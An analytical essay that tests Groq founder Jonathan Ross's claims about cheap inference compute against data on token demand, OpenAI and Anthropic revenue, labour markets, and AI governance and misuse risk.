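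OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and Terra 5.6-fold, while Sol gained 11 per cent. At the reduced prices, customers spent about 38 per cent more on Luna and more than twice as much on Terra. The implied elasticities are about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra, so the response was bigger than Ross's rule requires, at least for Terra.

Much of this was users switching from other models. Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 per cent to 7.8 per cent, and about three quarters of that gain came from other companies' models. Those companies didn't lose tokens overall, because the market was growing.

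A rough calculation suggests that more of Terra and Luna's growth came from switching between models than from new demand. OpenAI's share of all tokens rose from 7.1 to 12.4 per cent while its volume nearly doubled, so OpenRouter's total must have grown by about 14 per cent at most. If the earlier total is taken as 100 tokens, Terra and Luna went from less than 1 to about 9, a gain of 8. If total use would have grown by 11 per cent without the discount, as Sol's did, it would have reached 111. The discount then added only about 3 tokens, and the other 5 came from other models. Sol may be a poor guide to the rest of the market, and some of the 3 may have come from developers who used to buy directly from OpenAI and moved to OpenRouter for the lower price.

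OpenRouter also found that about 32 per cent of the customers who used Terra or Luna during the discount kept using them in the six days afterwards, and that daily volume was 38 per cent higher than during the discount. This is weaker evidence of lasting demand than it looks, because OpenAI's own price cuts stayed in place. After the discount ended, Luna still cost 80 per cent less than at its launch.

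### Why long-run demand may be stronger

Demirer and colleagues don't rule out a Jevons effect over several years, which a study of daily price changes can't detect. Companies take time to decide where to use AI, and a price cut that changes little this month may lead someone to build a new product next year.

Suppose a company would pay $20 to have an AI agent fix a fault in its software, but the job takes $200 worth of tokens. The company buys nothing, and would still buy nothing if the price fell by a tenth, so its measured elasticity would be zero. If the price falls to $10, the company may hand over every such fault, and each job takes far more tokens than a chatbot's answer. Elasticity estimated from many small price changes can therefore be low even when a large price cut would create a new market.

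Spending since the DeepSeek episode fits Ross's forecast much better than the investors' fear. OpenAI's compute budget is tripling in 2026, and Anthropic spent more on compute in the first half of the year than its estimated total for 2025. Rijo reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.956 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier.

It is much less clear that falling prices caused this. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. But the average price customers paid hardly changed during 2025, at around $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, because they kept moving to better models. In 2026 some of the best models became more expensive. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tunguz notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, double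 the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's leading model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations.

So customers bought far more tokens at prices that were steady or rising. An economist would call this a shift in demand, meaning that people want more at any given price, and the elasticity formula doesn't describe it. Ross could reply that the price of a token is the wrong measure, because a model at $50 per million tokens that finishes a job is better value than one at $5 that can't. That is fair, but it makes better models as important as cheaper compute, and labs get better models partly by spending more on training.

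Growth in demand may also be slowing. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, then grew by 47 per cent in the third. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks that growth could continue or that the market for products such as Anthropic's coding agent could be nearing saturation. Anthropic is betting heavily on growth, with purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure.

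At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year. Another of Ross's 100-fold increases would bring that to $6.8 trillion, or nearly 6 per cent of today's world output. A second would bring it to more than five times that output, so his rule can hold for at most about another decade for a company of this size.

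## Whether compute is the main constraint and its abundance brings prosperity, from September 2025

On 29 September 2025 the podcast 20VC released an interview in which Ross bet that OpenAI's revenue would almost double within a month if the company had twice as much compute for inference. 20VC's own page for the episode, *Groq Founder, Jonathan Ross* (2025), gives the agenda but does not quote him. Founderboat's *The Geopolitics of AI* (2025), a write-up of the episode, quotes the bet and his reason, that a company can give a better answer by using more compute on each query. A summary by bigdegenenergy (2025), which appears to be machine-written, adds that he made the same claim about Anthropic and pointed to rate limits, the caps both companies put on each customer's use.

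Ross extended the argument to countries. "The countries that control compute will control AI," he said, adding that compute requires energy. He warned that Europe would end up with a "tourist economy" if it didn't build power supplies quickly.

### Whether compute drives revenue

Nobody has run Ross's experiment, because nobody can double a company's chips overnight. The nearest substitute is OpenAI's growth. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reports that compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, and says that more compute would have brought in customers faster. She measures compute by the electrical power it uses. Epoch AI converts this into an equivalent number of H100s to account for newer chips doing more work per watt.

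| End of year | Power (GW) | H100 equivalents | Annualized revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | $6 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | $20 billion |

OpenAI earned about $10 billion a year per gigawatt of power throughout, which fits the wager well. The fit is worse when capacity is measured in H100 equivalents, which grew 17-fold while revenue grew tenfold. Revenue per H100 equivalent therefore fell from about $19,000 to $11,500.

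Ross's wager was about inference, which took a growing share of total compute. If inference used 26 per cent of the chips at the end of 2024 and half of them a year later, in line with Epoch AI's estimates of spending, inference compute rose nearly ninefold in 2025. Revenue rose 3.3-fold. On average, revenue rose by a little under 50 per cent for each doubling of inference compute, about half the rise Ross bet on. This estimate is rough because the shares are for whole years and the chip counts are for year ends.

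Even that figure doesn't show that compute brought in the revenue. Friar also says that revenue pays for the next round of compute. If OpenAI ordered one gigawatt for every $10 billion of sales it expected, power and revenue would rise together as they do in the table, even if an extra gigawatt would have earned nothing. A better model could also raise both, by attracting customers and by persuading investors to pay for more chips. Separating these explanations would require capacity to change for a reason unrelated to demand, such as a delayed data centre.

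Anthropic's growth fits the wager less well. Parekh (2026), who writes the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports from the company's securities filing that its compute costs rose by 300 per cent and its revenue by 1,368 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Some of the difference may come from moving chips from training to inference, but better products probably explain most of it.

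Anthropic grew this fast while it was short of compute. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* described paying customers facing usage limits and outages. The same month, OpenAI told investors in a memo that it had 1.9 GW of compute in 2025, compared with Anthropic's 1.4 GW, according to Quartz (2026). Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the memo's subject line was "Compute is the ballgame".

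Anthropic's revenue then grew by about 144 per cent in a single quarter. More compute might have let it grow faster, but OpenAI's advantage in compute didn't keep it ahead. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had already missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026 as it lost ground to Google and Anthropic. By the third quarter Anthropic's sales were running at $68 billion a year, compared with about $50 billion for OpenAI. Part of that gap comes from accounting. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic counts the full price of tokens sold through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share.

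The closest thing to Ross's experiment came in that third quarter, when Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) puts compute and infrastructure costs at 58 per cent of revenue, up from 48 per cent, so these costs rose by about 77 per cent while revenue rose by 47 per cent. But short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than long-term contracts, according to the filing quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). If it cost 50 per cent more, and Anthropic had bought none the quarter before, the amount of compute rose by about 47 per cent, the same as revenue. If the premium was smaller, compute grew faster than revenue.

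That quarter is compatible with Ross's view but doesn't confirm it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models.

Rate limits are weaker evidence of lost revenue than Ross suggests. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that companies apply them mostly to monthly subscriptions, because a heavy user on a $20 plan can cost more than $20 to serve. If OpenAI doubled that user's limit, it would pay for more compute and still collect $20. Any added revenue would have to come from new subscribers or from developers who pay per token and can't currently get enough tokens.

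By autumn 2026 OpenAI's problem was customer demand. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) had reported fast growth in August. But *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below the company's target. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that partly blames the new model's poor reception. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders say customers haven't increased their spending.

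If OpenAI's capacity is tripling this year along with its compute budget, it grew by about 20 per cent in the two months when revenue stayed flat. New data centres open in bursts, so the true figure could be quite different. Ross's wager may have been right when he made it, since Fortune (2025) reported that an OpenAI spokesman said in November 2025 that demand exceeded the supply of compute. The wager doesn't describe the company a year after Ross made it. Ross has also said, in a quotation on his profile *Jonathan Ross*, that people will need more compute for as long as civilization has unsolved problems, such as cancer. That is probably true, but OpenAI earns revenue only from needs that somebody will pay for.

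### Chips, money and electricity

The companies that sell compute still say they can't meet demand. Tunguz quotes Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent Alphabet, calling the company "supply constrained" in mid-2026, and Andy Jassy, who expects Amazon to fall short in 2026 and 2027. Both have an interest in saying this because they have to justify heavy spending to investors, but Amazon is also backing the claim with $220 billion of spending this year.

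Chips can be scarce even while OpenAI's sales are flat, because customers who move to Google or Anthropic still need them. AI companies also order capacity years ahead, which is risky. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has to pay for its compute while its customers can leave at any time. If the labs' sales stalled together, the cloud companies' shortage could turn into a surplus.

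Ross told Masters of Scale that customers complain that compute is too expensive, and rarely that there is too little of it. He thinks the two complaints mean the same thing. More supply would address both by lowering the price. But most things are too expensive for some buyers, so the complaint alone doesn't show that compute is scarcer than the other things a business needs.

Some people in the industry think money is the scarcer input. A sponsored article in The Information puts the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion and the cost of meeting demand in 2030 at close to $7 trillion. It relies on executives from three companies that borrow heavily to buy chips and rent them out. One of the executives, Charles Fisher of Lambda, called the problem more one of "choreography" than of capital, because customers arrive faster than anyone can build.

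In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), $213.8 billion of its compute commitments are conditional or can be terminated, and some depend on another company's financing. OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its valuation, though Forlini reports that it still has $130 billion on its balance sheet. Investors consider expected sales when deciding how much to invest, so capital tends to become scarce when demand looks doubtful.

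Compute needs electricity, however much money is available. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's 1.9 GW could supply about 1.5 million American homes. Ross says the LPU uses less energy than a GPU because it avoids moving data along wires to external memory. By his account, a GPU uses more energy moving that data than an LPU uses in total.

His claim that a country needs its own compute is less convincing. He told Masters of Scale that inference is "a global game" and that Groq's chips in Saudi Arabia serve users worldwide. Businesses in a country with few chips can therefore buy inference from abroad, as long as the supplier stays willing to sell. Hosting chips also gives a government no control over models that foreign labs trained. Having its own energy and compute does protect a country from being cut off, but that is a narrower benefit than controlling AI.

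Ross has since moved away from the idea of a single main constraint. In *The Inference Revolution* (2026), a conversation at an investment conference in May, he criticized investors for always asking what the bottleneck is. "Every time a bottleneck gets big enough, people solve it," he said. He expected engineers to solve the shortage of memory, then the scarcest component, by finding ways to use less of it if it stayed expensive. This account is more plausible than the wager, because a company that solves its shortage of compute may then find its sales limited by a disappointing model.

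### From cheaper goods to a shortage of workers

Ross expects AI to cause "massive labor shortages". He told 20VC that AI would make everything from coffee to housing cheaper, that people would then choose to work less, and that new industries would need workers. He also expects better service to increase demand. On Masters of Scale, he described an acquaintance who never calls customer support but had just had an excellent call, in which AI did everything except a final check by a human. The acquaintance said he would call more often if it were always like that.

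If a call used to take ten minutes of an employee's time and now takes one, customers must call ten times as often to keep the same number of people employed. A shortage of workers would require even more calls.

So far AI has made some goods more expensive. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the market researcher IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 per cent this year, with AI taking about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Ross told Masters of Scale that anyone who can speak will be able to start a business with AI, and that this will "unlock" billions of people, including in Africa and India. Many of them would need a cheap phone to do it. The price rise is an effect of the build-out, though, and by Ross's reasoning it will pass once manufacturers make more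 memory or engineers need less of it.

Lasting price cuts depend on how much of a product's cost AI can remove. If office work made up 15 per cent of the cost of a new house, free AI would lower the price by 15 per cent at most, because the buyer would still pay for the land, materials and building work.

People also need an income before they can choose to work less. Someone whose pay falls by 10 per cent when prices fall by 10 per cent is no closer to retiring. International Business Times reported in December that pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Many things affect that share, and AI may not be the cause. But if more of the gains go to company owners, people with large shareholdings can stop working and most others can't. Ross's argument depends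 on some way of spreading the gains, which cheap compute doesn't provide.

The productivity gains are also small so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, a rate at the low end of the range over the past two years.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find someone who wants it, so the bottleneck seems to have moved to those tasks. This gives some support to Ross's prediction of a labour shortage, since workers who are good at those tasks become more valuable. It also suggests that cheap compute won't bring prosperity by itself.

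The job figures don't show a general shortage of workers. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported by Axios in November, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people companies never hired, and the study gives AI as a possible cause. ChatGPT had been out for only five months in April 2023, so AI probably had little to do with the start of the decline.

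Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, Fortune reported in December. By those figures, AI has created more jobs than companies say they have cut because of it. But the construction jobs will last only until the data centres are built, and the layoff count excludes office jobs that companies decided not to fill.

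To support his forecast, Ross has said that 98 per cent of Americans farmed a century ago. The real figure was about a quarter. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (US Department of Agriculture, 2005) puts agriculture's share of the workforce at 41 per cent in 1900, 21.5 per cent in 1930 and 1.9 per cent in 2000. Ross may have been thinking of the share of Americans who don't farm today, which is about 98 per cent.

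The analogy still partly holds with the right numbers. Farming shrank from 40% of American jobs to about 2%, and nearly everyone found other work. But this took a century, and much of it happened as farmers' children chose different careers. An accountant whose job disappears in five years has much less time to adjust. Former farm workers also moved into factory and office jobs that tractors couldn't do, while AI may learn to do the new jobs too. Ross takes for granted that people will stay better or cheaper than AI at a large amount of useful work, which a labour shortage would require.

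### Attacks, human agency and rules on training compute

Ross has said he fears people attacking each other with AI. He told Masters of Scale that he worries less about AI taking over than about how people will find purpose when they don't have to work. He compares them to the children of very rich parents, who could live on a trust fund and sit on a couch all day. He also worries that people will hand their decisions to AI because deciding is hard. He thinks it's wise to hand over simple decisions, since a person can make only so many in a day, but wants people to keep the important ones. Groq made preserving human agency one of its core missions.

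Ross also worries about unequal access. He says that if one competitor can call on the equivalent of a thousand PhD students and the other can't, the result is an imbalance, so everyone should have AI. This is a good argument about business but a weaker one about attacks, because equal access doesn't make attack and defence equally easy.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. A thousand attempts would cost $168,000 at that price, or $16,800 if inference became ten times cheaper.

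Real attacks would be harder because the test had no active defenders, the models ran with their safeguards off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Defenders can also use cheap inference to find their own weaknesses first. But they still have to fix those weaknesses, and cheaper tokens are little help to a hospital that can't take its systems offline for an update.

Cheap inference also weakens rules that rely on training compute. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that such thresholds could fail if developers add capability at inference, such as by letting a model reason for longer. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, a model trained with a tenth of that compute could match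 one at the threshold by using about ten times as much inference for each answer, but the law would not presume that it poses a systemic risk.

For now, the cost of inference provides some protection against misuse. If a dangerous task takes $100,000 of compute, few people can afford it, and a cloud company might notice those who try. Ord makes the related point that stolen model weights are less useful to a thief who can't afford to run them. Ross told Masters of Scale that Groq's mission was "to drive the cost of compute to zero", and these protections weaken as that cost falls. Regulators would have to test models with much more inference than most users can afford today, because a later fall in price could make the same abilities affordable to everyone without any new training.
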